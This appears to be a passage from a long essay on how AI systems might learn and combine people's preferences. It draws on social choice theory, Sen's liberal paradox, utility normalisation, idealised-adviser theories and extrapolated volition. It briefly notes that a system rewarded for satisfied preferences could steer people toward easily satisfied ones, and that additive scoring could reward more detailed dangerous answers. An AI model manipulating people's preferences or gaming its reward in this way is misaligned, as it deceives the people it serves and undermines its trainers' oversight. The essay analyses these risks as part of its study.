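The network's only arrow runs from the room to the visitors, because the preference about visitors depends on the room. Leaving the television aside, these entries determine the whole order, from best to worst: a single room with visitors, a single room without, a shared room without, and a shared room with. For ten yes-or-no issues, each depending on at most one other and with no circles of dependence, the network would need at most 19 entries, while a full ranking would have to order 1,024 packages.

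The drawback of this saving is that the network leaves some comparisons undecided. It doesn't show, for example, whether a patient in a single room would give up the television to have visitors. A system that has to make this trade-off should ask about it instead of treating the two options as equally good.

Networks can also help in choosing an order for voting. If everyone's preference about visitors depends on the room, and nobody's preference about the room depends on visitors, the hospital can settle the room first and then ask about visitors. The three new services have no such order, because whether people want one depends on the other two. The system would have to ask about packages of services, or at least about the few that seem affordable.

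### Adding helpfulness to harmlessness

Developers face the same problem when they score an AI system's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and add up the scores. Suppose a patient asks the hospital's chatbot how to make a medicine work faster. The answer can be safe or dangerous, and detailed or vague. Detail makes a safe answer better and a dangerous one worse, so most people would rank the answers in this order:

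| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and detailed | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Safe and vague | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Dangerous and vague | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dangerous and detailed | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The sum puts the last two in the wrong order. Giving harmlessness more weight wouldn't fix this, because both dangerous answers score zero for it. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for making its dangerous answers more detailed. Multiplying the scores would give the right order here if safe answers got 1 for harmlessness and dangerous ones got −1, since the products would be 8, 3, −3 and −8.

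Annotators might avoid the problem by giving the detailed dangerous answer a lower harmlessness score than the vague one. Adding the scores could then work if harmlessness had enough weight. But the harmlessness score would now depend on detail, and the result would rely on every annotator adjusting it in the same way. Clear instructions about whether to judge the topic or the likely harm of the whole answer would help.

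Conitzer and colleagues suggest a design that allows such dependence. People rank answers and explain their rankings by saying how well each answer satisfies each of several principles. The system learns to rate answers separately on each principle and to combine those ratings. The design doesn't require the combination to be a sum, so it could include a rule that detail counts against a dangerous answer.

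Developers can test whether they need such a rule by asking people for overall comparisons between answers that vary in both qualities. They can then fit one model that adds the two scores and another that also includes their product, and see which predicts new comparisons better. Seven qualities make 21 pairs, so it makes sense to start with those where a bad score on one quality could change whether people want more of the other.

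## Whose preferences count, and how much?

Before a developer can ask people what they want, someone has to choose which people to ask. A hospital would probably start with its patients and staff, but its decisions also affect visitors, neighbours who hear the ambulances, and anyone who will need the building in 2060.

Baum calls the question of whose preferences count "standing". He argues that designers can't leave it to the people the system serves, because the system would first need a definition of that group. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A system could likewise ask people whom to include, but the result would depend on whom it asked, how it asked and how it counted the replies. Designers therefore have to make at least the initial decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation themselves.

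Designers decide who has standing (whose preferences count) even if they never think about it, and they sometimes decide badly. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. One study found that the way such cars are programmed can change their energy efficiency per mile by 13%. A fleet that learned from hurried passengers could cause a lot of extra pollution, and the people who breathed it would have had no say in how the cars drove. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene.

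The harder cases involve people who can't take part. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum thinks that excluding children may not matter much as long as their parents' preferences count, because parents care a great deal about their children's welfare. People who will live in later centuries have weaker advocates. In a review of 41 studies of how people value later gains against present ones, the discount rates ran from −6%, which means valuing later gains more than present ones, to infinity, which means giving later gains no value. A system that learned how much to value the future only from living people could end up almost anywhere in that range, depending on how it measured their preferences.

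Animals' behaviour reveals something about their preferences, but designers don't know what it is like to be a cow, so interpreting that behaviour takes even bigger assumptions than interpreting people's. AI systems, if they ever deserve a say, raise a different problem, because anyone with enough computers can copy them. If every copy had a vote, the copies could outvote everyone else. Baum sees a dilemma between allowing that and denying a vote to beings that may deserve one.

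Having a say is different from having one's interests counted. A newborn has no opinion about the rota but has a strong interest in whether a midwife is on duty. Sen (1999) points out that voting gives no direct representation to people who don't vote, whereas a judgement about social welfare can't ignore the interests of the less assertive. A hospital system could reasonably count newborns' interests without giving them a say.

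### Two readers and one book

The people whose preferences count also have preferences about one another. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the examples of the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Most people would leave these choices to you, even if a majority had preferences about them. Sen proved that protecting even a very small private sphere can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences.

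The usual illustration has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, whom Econlib calls Mr Prude and Mr Lewd. They rank the outcomes like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

In an example from Amartya Sen, two men, Prude and Lewd, disagree about who should read a book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each man decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and society prefers one outcome to another whenever both men do. Society then prefers nobody reading the book to Prude reading it, Prude reading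 it to Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, so its preferences form a cycle.

- Prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so "nobody" beats "Prude".
- Lewd prefers reading it himself to nobody reading it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody".
- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude" beats "Lewd".

The result is a cycle, although both men have consistent rankings and nobody has taken a majority vote. The methods for breaking majority cycles don't help much here, because there are no margins to compare. To break this cycle, the system must override either one man's right or a preference that both men share. Sen concluded that society should not always follow unanimous preferences. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict can persist even if the theory allows people to describe the same events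 differently.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, keeps both principles by letting people give up their rights. Lewd could promise to leave the book alone if Prude reads it. Both men would accept, because otherwise Lewd will read it, and both would rather Prude did. This seems right for two people who can meet and trust each other. It works less well for a system with 10,000 users, because the system can't arrange a contract for every pair and someone would have to check that Prude read the book. The system also shouldn't make the trade for users without asking, since part of the point of a right is that its holder decides whether to give it up.

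### Should preferences about others count?

Excluding preferences about others would remove the cycle. If each man cared only about whether he himself read the book, Prude would want not to read it and Lewd would want to. Neither man would then prefer any other outcome to Lewd reading it.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin argued for excluding preferences about what other people get. As BLTC Research summarises his view, my wish to be rich and your wish to be rich should both count, but my wish that you be poor should not. He thought counting such wishes amounts to double counting. Suppose two patients both want the single room, and a nurse with nothing at stake likes one of them better. If the system counts the nurse's preference, the better-liked patient wins by two to one.

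The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this isn't double counting, because the nurse and the two patients each count once, and the nurse has used their own share on somebody else's behalf. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. But counting the nurse's preference is still somewhat unattractive, because it means a patient can lose the room for being unpopular.

The case for excluding preferences is stronger when they are hostile. Chang discusses Bernard Williams's example of a small minority whose mere presence upsets a prejudiced majority. Suppose expelling a family of five would take 10,000 units of utility from each member and give 1 to each hostile neighbour. A system that adds up utilities will favour expulsion once there are more than 50,000 hostile neighbours.

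Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, defends adding up utilities by setting aside highly unusual cases. He thinks people should nearly always follow firm general principles and use detailed calculation mainly to choose them. Chang doubts that the cases are so unusual, because for any strength of prejudice, some ratio of persecutors to victims would make total utility favor persecution. An AI system with a hundred million users would encounter lopsided ratios all the time. Hare's separation of principles from calculation still suggests a sensible design, in which designers use people's utilities to choose firm protections that the system doesn't recalculate in every case.

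Harsanyi, who otherwise wanted to add up everybody's utilities, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based his theory on goodwill towards others, and held that a person's hostile preferences should not count, although their other preferences should. Sen went further and questioned whether utilities contain enough information at all. In an example that Chang reports, a poor person gains utility and a rich person loses it, either because the government taxes the rich person or because it lets the poor person torture the rich one. If everyone's utility is the same in both cases, a system that uses only utilities must treat the two cases as equally good.

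Excluding every preference about others would remove much more than malice. *Aggregation* counts views about safety and fairness among these preferences, along with wanting AI systems not to deceive anyone. The exclusion would also remove a daughter's wish that her father not be in pain and a surgeon's wish that poor patients get the same care as rich ones.

Excluding preferences about others would also affect everyone who lacks standing. Baum worried less about children because their parents would look after them, but a parent's wish for a child to be well is a preference about someone else. A system that denied children standing and also excluded preferences about others would have no record that children matter. The same goes for animals and future people. Designers who want to exclude these preferences should therefore first decide who has standing, and give these groups some standing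 of their own.

It seems better to generally count people's preferences about others, but to protect private matters, such as what a patient reads, and to exclude hostile preferences when the system can identify them, which is difficult.

### What a system would have to detect

A system can look for preferences about others by holding a person's own outcome fixed and changing what happens to somebody else. For example, a nurse whose shift and pay stay the same may still prefer that patients don't smoke on the balcony. The nurse may disapprove of the smoking, or the smoke may be drifting into the staff room. To find out, the system could ask whether the nurse would still mind the smoking without ever being able to see, smell or hear about it.

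Even then, one answer may not be enough. The nurse may object to smoking only when the patient has lung disease, and the motive could be kindness or contempt. To exclude hostile preferences and keep caring ones, the system has to learn why people want things, and comparisons between options don't include reasons.

Some preferences are about a person's own life but depend on their attitude to others. For example, a patient may ask for a room away from foreign patients. The request concerns their own room, so a test based only on who is affected would allow it. Chang treats such preferences as a separate problem. And if people know that the system ignores disapproval but counts lost sleep, some who disapprove will report losing sleep.

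In RLHF, most labels record a view about what somebody else should get, because the annotator usually doesn't need an answer to the question. Excluding all preferences about others would therefore leave very little data. A developer could ask annotators to judge what would serve the person who asked, and separately collect views about what nobody should receive. The first kind of judgment is still a preference about others, but one that most people would want to count.

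### Comparing strengths between people

Suppose the designers have decided which people to count, and which of their preferences. Under Harsanyi's theorem, they should then add up people's weighted utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. The utilities alone don't determine the weights either, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

People constantly compare utilities between people in ordinary life, although Arrow held that doing so "has no meaning". *Affect, desire and interpretation* describes two friends who plan to exercise together. If one slightly prefers running and the other strongly prefers walking, they should walk, other things being equal. Sen adds that we can be confident that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without knowing an exact rate of exchange between his utility and theirs. Sen calls this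 partial comparability.

Comparisons of this kind change what Arrow's theorem implies. Measuring strengths within each person isn't enough, and Sen proved that the impossibility remains. To measure how strongly someone prefers A to B, a system has to compare that difference with another one, such as the difference between B and C. But Arrow's independence condition doesn't let the rule use C when it ranks A against B. Comparisons between people do remove the impossibility, even if they show only who is better off. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out which rules can then meet Arrow's conditions and treat everyone equally:

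| What the system can compare between people | What the rule can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No rule works |
| Levels (who is better off) | Follow the person at one position, such as the worst off |
| Differences (who gains more) | Add up utilities |
| Both | Either of these, and some rules in between |

If only utility levels can be compared between people, a rule that gives people with lower utility at least as much weight as people with higher utility has to focus on the worst off.

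Roberts warns that even the last row is restrictive. Suppose a system ranks two people at 10 each equal to one at 8 and one at 14. Shrinking or stretching the scale around 10 changes none of the comparisons, so the system must also rank two people at 10 equal to one at 9 and one at 12, or one at 6 and one at 18. This means it can't give more weight to inequality as inequality grows.

He also shows why a system needs information about other options. Suppose a change would benefit a patient more than it would harm either of two nurses. If the nurses lose 4 and 3, the change does more harm than good when the patient gains 5, but more good than harm when the patient gains 10. The order is the same in both cases, so knowing who gains or loses more isn't enough. With a suitable third outcome, the system can find a single difference for one nurse that equals both losses together, and compare that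 with the patient's gain.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it an "unfortunate idea" to impose Arrow's independence condition on ethical methods of combining preferences, and Roberts's example is a good reason to agree. Even when a system has only rankings, it can use the other options to estimate how strong each preference is. If it assumes that each step down a person's ranking is equally large on average, adding up the estimated utilities gives the Borda rule. A standard reward model therefore ranks options as if it were adding up utilities estimated this way.

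### Three ways to set the scale

The simplest way to compare people's preferences is to assign 1 to each person's best outcome and 0 to their worst. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this is the only way to compare people if utilities represent nothing but strength of preference. Sen had already objected that other scales are just as even-handed, such as one that assigns 0 to the worst outcome and makes each person's utilities add up to 1.

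Scaling from 0 to 1 fixes only each person's highest and lowest scores, so it gives a lot of influence to people who divide everything into good and bad. Suppose Dora gives five of ten hospital plans 1 and the other five 0. Eve gives one plan 1, one plan 0, four plans 0.55 and four plans 0.45. In a choice between two of Eve's eight middle plans, Dora can move the total by 1 and Eve by at most 0.1.

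*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends equalising variance instead. Variance measures how far a person's utilities spread around their average. Dora's standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.5, and Eve's is about 0.23. After dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, Dora can move the total by 2 and Eve by about 0.44. Eve still has less influence on the middling plans, which is reasonable since she cares less about them, but her influence relative to Dora's has more than doubled.

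The paper's main argument for equalising variance is that it gives everyone an equal say. Each person's utilities can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each outcome. If a person is indifferent between all outcomes, their point lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and they have no effect on the decision. The further a point is from that line, the more effect it has. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising variance puts everybody equally far from the line. But the argument depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, the argument supports 0-to-1 scaling instead. The paper develops the argument mainly for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same for combining people's preferences.

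Anchored scales use the same named outcomes for everyone. Health economists often give being dead 0 and full health 1, then ask people to place other conditions relative to these. The anchors are easy to understand and don't depend on what else is on the list. But the method assumes that the difference between death and full health matters equally to everyone. That difference may be small for a very old patient who has accepted dying, and dividing by it will make all the patient's other preferences look strong. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, a paper on anchoring, says that choosing the properties such a method should have is a normative and arbitrary decision.

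Money can also serve as an anchor. Roberts describes a method that replaces each outcome with the income that would leave the person equally well off in some standard situation. These incomes can be added up, but £1,000 matters less to a rich patient than to a poor one, so the total would probably give the rich patient's preferences too much weight.

### The person with extreme utilities

If a system adds up utilities as people report them, someone who values their favourite outcome at a million will decide nearly everything. Philosophers call a person with such strong preferences a utility monster. Scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 limits this person to the same range as everyone else, and equalising variance limits them to the same spread.

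The limit is a sensible protection against exaggeration, but it can be unfair when someone's numbers are large because they have more at stake. For example, if one patient needs morphine and another would like a different pillow, a system that rescales their utilities separately for each decision will treat the two requests as equally strong. The paper on normalisation therefore favours scaling each person's utilities once, across all the decisions they might face, so that some decisions can matter more to them than others.

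Scaling each decision separately can also bring back cycles. When there are only two options, each person gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so adding the scores is the same as a majority vote. The patient, nurse and surgeon in the first section would then produce the same cycle, however strong their preferences were.

Preferences based on sacred values are harder to fit on any scale. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute beyond a certain limit, and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. Measured by what each person would accept in exchange, both preferences are infinitely strong, so their sum is undefined. Capping the strength of each preference makes the calculation possible, but it means treating each person as willing to make a trade they would refuse.

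### How a new outcome changes an old choice

Ann, Ben and Cal have to choose between X and Y. Ann and Cal value X at 10 and Y at 0, and Ben values X at 0 and Y at 8. When each person's values are scaled from 0 to 1, Ann and Cal each give X a score of 1 and Ben gives Y a score of 1, so X wins by 2 to 1.

Then somebody discovers a third possible outcome, Z, perhaps a kind of accident that nobody had thought of. It is worth −90 to Ann and Cal and 4 to Ben. Ann's and Cal's scales now run from −90 to 10, so Y, at 0, is nine tenths of the way up:

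| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Z | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Y now wins and Z comes last, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. When the surgeon switched between timetables, the surgeon's own preference changed with the menu, but here only the scale has changed. Ann and Cal together used to add 2 to X's lead over Y, and now they add 0.2, while Ben still takes away 1. Y would have won with any Z that Ann and Cal valued below −10.

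Equalising variance gives the same reversal. X leads by 2 standard deviations with two outcomes, but Y leads by about 2 when all three outcomes are weighted equally.

Ann can prevent the change by lying. If she reports that Z is no worse than Y, her scores become 1, 0 and 0, and X beats Y by 2 to 1.9. So the method rewards people for hiding what they fear most. Changing the scale can't fully solve this. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every way of normalising utilities that respects unanimity is both vulnerable to lying and dependent on irrelevant alternatives, unless it lets one person dictate.

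One might reply, in the spirit of Pearce, that Z is relevant because it shows that the difference between X and Y is small compared with other things that matter to Ann and Cal. If everyone has about the same capacity to care, the new scale may be more accurate than the old one. But that defence works only if the list of outcomes is equally complete for everyone. There are presumably outcomes that Ben would find as terrible as Ann and Cal find Z. Until someone discovers them, Ben's preference for Y will look stronger than it should.

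### Keeping the scale steady

The obvious fix is to set everyone's scale using a fixed reference set of outcomes and let new outcomes score outside that scale's range. If X and Y are the reference set, Z scores −9 for Ann, −9 for Cal and 0.5 for Ben. The totals are 2 for X, 1 for Y and −17.5 for Z, so X still wins, and the scores also reflect how much Ann and Cal want to avoid Z.

The result now depends on who chooses the set. If it had included Z from the start, Y would have won. A small set can also create a utility monster by accident, because someone who is nearly indifferent between the reference outcomes has a very short scale. If Ben had valued Y at 0.1 instead of 8, then Z, at 4, would have scored 40 for him, and Z would have won by a wide margin. A reference set should therefore be large and varied, and include serious losses of several kinds, so that everyone cares about something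 in it. A hospital could include severe pain, blindness, losing one's job and the death of a close relative.

Another repair weights outcomes by how likely they are to come up. If the system equalises variance with a weight of 1% on Z and splits the rest equally between X and Y, Y still wins, but only just. With a weight of 0.1% on Z, X wins comfortably. Scaling from 0 to 1 can't use such weights, because even the least likely outcome can set one end of the scale. The drawback is that someone has to supply the probabilities, including those for outcomes that aren't on the list yet.

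With Sen's partial comparability, the designers don't have to choose one exact scale. Suppose they agree only that one of Ben's units is worth between half and twice as much as one of Ann's or Cal's. X is then worth 20 in total, and Y is worth between 4 and 16. X wins at every rate in that range, and Z has no effect on the comparison. If the winner depended on the rate, the system would have to leave X and Y unranked or ask someone to decide. The range has to come from outside the utilities, for example from what the designers know about the people's circumstances.

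These repairs work well together. A system could use a broad reference set for its ordinary calculations and check whether the choice survives a reasonable range of weights. When someone discovers an important new outcome, designers may want to add it to the set, since a fixed scale would leave out whatever the new outcome reveals about people. They should compare the choices under the old and new scales before switching. In this case the choices would differ, and Ann and Cal could ask why they should lose X because they are afraid of Z.

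## How can a system learn what people want among outcomes nobody has imagined?

Ann, Ben and Cal each knew what outcome Z was worth to them as soon as somebody discovered it, but few real people could do that. Nobody in the hospital has a view on whether a machine should tell a family that a relative has died, and if asked tomorrow, most would have to make up their minds on the spot. In the system's records, their answers would look like any other preference, though they might have answered differently on another day.

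### Why a preference may be missing

Sometimes a person has never thought about the outcome. A nurse who has broken bad news a hundred times could probably form a view about the machine in ten minutes. In other cases the person lacks the concepts needed to judge the outcome. A patient in 1900 couldn't have said whether a hospital may sell people's genetic data, and anyone who explained genes to that patient would have had to choose what to mention first.

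Some outcomes are easy to describe but hard to judge without living through them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and also changes what they care about. Tasting durian meets only the first condition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hearing that the fruit smells like dead rats doesn't tell you what eating it is like or how you would value it. Becoming a parent meets both conditions. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that a decision to have a child, or not to have one, isn't rational if it rests on what people imagine parenthood would be like for them.

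*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) replies that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes some ways they might do so. Elizabeth Harman suggests that caring for a much younger sibling gives at least some evidence about parenthood, though Paul answers that such a person may already have been transformed. Statistics can also help, but Sarah Moss points out that they can mislead. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know which group they will be in can't rely on the 50%.

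The critics seem right about the estimates. A deaf patient considering an operation that would let them hear can find out how many similar patients were glad they had it. But if the operation changes the patient's preferences, we can't use that number to decide which preferences should count. People who say afterwards that they are glad are judging by their new preferences, and someone who now values life in a Deaf community may not want to become someone who cares about it less.

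Finally, a person may know everything relevant about two options and still neither prefer one nor be indifferent. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. A student may feel this way about careers in surgery and music. Explaining the options further won't produce a preference, and if the system requires an answer, that answer may reveal very little about what the person wants.

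### Preferences made by the question

Slovic and Lichtenstein took their experiments on reversed preferences to a casino in Las Vegas, where people gambled with their own money. One bet offered an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. Another offered a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they set a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet asked more for the second.

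Naming a price probably draws attention to the money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. If people had consulted a ranking already in their heads, both methods should have revealed it. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference while they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind. This doesn't make every answer arbitrary, since hardly anyone would prefer 12 chips to 79 at the same odds. But people have to construct more of their preference when the options are unfamiliar, so their answers about unimagined outcomes should be treated with particular caution.

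In 1993 Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory advised researchers who ask such questions to help people build a defensible set of values, as architects would, rather than dig for an existing one, as archaeologists would. This is sensible advice for a neutral adviser, but an AI system may not be neutral. If training rewards it for satisfying the preferences it has recorded, it will earn more reward when its questions lead people to form preferences that are easy to satisfy.

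### Asking a better-informed self

A person who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would not want it if they knew what it was. Since Henry Sidgwick in 1874, many philosophers have held that what is good for people is what they would want with full information. The simplest version of this idea fails when people need to learn something. For example, someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but they wouldn't want to look it up if they already knew.

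Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids the problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this account, something is good for a person if a version of them who was fully and vividly informed about themselves and their circumstances, and free from errors of reasoning, would want their actual self to want it. For example, the adviser already knows when a film starts, but would want the actual person to look it up.

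David Enoch asks why the adviser's wishes should carry any authority. We keep a watch's battery charged because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. So anyone who improves people's desires before consulting them seems to assume that the right answer exists independently of those desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. A careful ice cream test has people clean their palates between flavours, even though only their own taste makes one flavour their favourite. This suggests that designers can justify correcting someone's picture of the options in the same way, but need a separate defence for changing the person's character, because that changes the tastes being consulted.

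Sobel had also attacked full-information theories. Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 set out his four objections from 1994 in an essay on ideal advisers and AI:

- The adviser's views would change over time, so there would be many advisers, who may disagree.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can spoil a person's judgement of the next. The adviser would need amnesia between lives, and when the memories returned, each life might look very different from how it had felt.
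- Going through all this could drive the adviser mad.
- The adviser might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised two further problems, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. First, the adviser needs empathy to understand how much a blunt person hurts their friends. A blunt person without empathy may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. Second, Rosati doubts that the adviser could exist, because anyone able to appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality left to make them prefer either.

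Norlin points out that these arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything, and that an adviser who knew all that the actual person is capable of knowing might escape them. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting people's personal ideals among their motives, so that the adviser can also address what kind of person they want to be. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, which no moral theory could deliver. That reply is convincing for a system that only needs good evidence about what people want. It helps less if the adviser's verdict is supposed to *define* what is good for someone, because then there is no separate fact for the verdict to get wrong.

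Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of a person and having them vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. They think this answers Sobel's first three objections but perhaps not the last, and they warn that choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most possible lives end in insanity. A parliament also needs a voting rule, and majority voting among three versions of one patient can produce a cycle, just as it can among a patient, a nurse and a surgeon.

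### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky illustrated coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for a very powerful AI, with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request but leave him disappointed. A helper could tell him where the diamond is, let him look, give him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Yudkowsky was interested in the sense of "wants" in which Fred wants box B all along, even while asking for box A.

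The proposal asks what people would want under four conditions. If they knew more, they would ask for the right box. If they thought faster, they would notice better ways to get what they wanted. If they were more like the people they wished to be, they would lose some of their current desires. For example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that future Fred would be horrified by the murder. The fourth condition is that people had "grown up farther together". People learn from one another, so a system that modeled each person developing alone would misjudge what they would want.

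A comment under the 2013 essay describes the simplest way to carry out the first step. The system builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. This would work well for Fred's boxes and for the glass of bleach. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation alone can't justify separating a person's values from everything else that produces their behaviour.

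People may be able to rule out an outcome even when they lack the concepts for it. Fred, for example, comes from remote islands where nobody has heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say how to design one, and different courses of education might lead him to different designs. But he already wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never seen one.

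Yudkowsky calls the gap between Fred and his idealised self "distance". The distance is short if Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation, medium if he would first need long education and argument, and long if he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would agree to and too fond of running other people's lives.

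He proposed that an AI acting on behalf of humanity would need strong, widespread agreement among idealised people to steer the world towards a specific future, but much less agreement to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. That may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should fail visibly and safely.

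This asymmetry limits the damage a bad prediction can do. It also favours the status quo, which disadvantages anyone who is badly off now. And no one can ask idealised people to confirm that they agree.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong proposed another approach in 2019 that stays closer to people as they are. It starts from partial preferences, which are judgements people make when they imagine two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. These judgements are part of how people think, so a system that could identify them could learn from more than people's behaviour. Armstrong accepts that treating them as what the person wants is still a normative assumption.

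At any moment, people have very few such judgements in mind. *One-step hypothetical preferences* therefore considers how someone would react to a short prompt, such as a friend's question, if it were the first of its kind they met that week. The prompt can be a strange question, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but the reaction is that of the actual person, not a wiser version of them. The system would have to estimate most of these reactions, because nobody could answer so many questions and each question actually asked changes the person a little.

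The system would extend a judgement to new situations by using the ideas connected with it. Someone who prefers "natural" food may mean food that is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. "Natural" may stop making sense for foods nobody has seen yet, but the system can still check whether they are healthy.

The system then gives each judgement a weight and adds them up. Preferences about one's own preferences can change the weights. Suppose the hospital's system estimates a nurse's reactions to the idea that a machine should phone families after a death:

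| Judgement | Favours | First weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families should hear as soon as possible | machine | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody should be alone with news like that | nurse | 4 | 4 |
| I would rather not make those calls | machine | 2 | 0.5 |

At first the machine wins by 5 to 4. But the nurse also thinks that their own discomfort shouldn't decide how families are treated. If this wish cuts the third weight to a quarter, the nurse wins by 4 to 3.5. A cut of less than half would leave the machine ahead, so the answer depends on how the system converts the strength of the nurse's wish into a change of weight. Armstrong would start with a default method and let people's views about the method adjust it. Such wishes can also form loops. A wish for simple values, for example, is itself simple and could keep strengthening itself. He therefore lets each wish affect only those below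 it in a fixed order.

Critics worry that many people are both ignorant and confident about what they ought to want. Armstrong proposes giving their ordinary preferences more weight in such cases, but then someone has to decide who is ignorant. The system also can't resolve the hardest cases by grouping similar judgements. For example, a person who wants conscious beings to be happy may have no idea whether a particular machine is conscious.

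### Many ways to ask and to idealise

*One-step hypothetical preferences* predicts that answers will depend on wording and timing, and more so for novel questions than for familiar ones. A hospital could measure this by asking half its staff to think first about a family that would have to wait an hour for a free nurse, and the other half about a child who would learn from a machine that their mother had died, then asking everyone the same general question about the machine. If 70% of the first group accepted the machine and 40% of the second did, averaging the results to 55% would hide the difference. The system would have learned that people care about both waiting and comfort, but not how they balance the two.

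Idealising people doesn't remove the problem, because there are many ways to do it. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several, including giving people all the relevant information, having them imagine the facts vividly, removing their biases, and letting representatives of different perspectives argue, vote or bet. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that there is a single correct way to idealise a person. People's values formed in a narrow range of circumstances, and the order in which someone meets new arguments may determine what they end up valuing. If one version of a nurse hears first about waiting families and another hears first about the bereaved child, further reflection could make their views diverge.

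A system can still compare several reasonable methods and act on the conclusions they share. Every version of the nurse would probably object if the machine told the wrong family. If the methods disagree about whether the machine should make the call at all, the system should record the question as open.

### Idealise first or combine first?

Suppose Fred, his sister and a neighbour must agree on one box to open. Fred wants the diamond and his sister wants the ruby, and each thinks the gem they want is in box A. The neighbour also wants the diamond and knows it is in B. The ruby is in C, and A is empty. If the three vote before the system corrects their beliefs, A wins by two to one. The system can't then correct the group's choice by correcting the reason for it, because Fred voted for A to get the diamond and his sister voted for A to get the ruby. If the system corrects everyone's beliefs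 before the vote, Fred and the neighbour choose B, the sister chooses C, and B wins.

It makes sense to correct factual mistakes person by person before combining preferences. It is less clear whether changes that come from reflection should also be worked out separately. In 2010 Nick Tarleton described a method that idealises each person separately and then has the idealised people negotiate. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up "together" has them interact to some extent while they are still being idealised. Discussion can bring people closer to agreement and show them objections they would never have thought of, but it can also let confident people talk others out of what they want.

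Designers could compare the views people reach by reflecting alone with those they reach by reflecting together. If the views match, the order doesn't matter. If they differ, records of each person's view before and after the discussion would help designers tell whether people changed their minds because of new arguments or because they were outnumbered.

### Three cautious rules

Some gaps will remain after all this, and the system still needs a rule for them.

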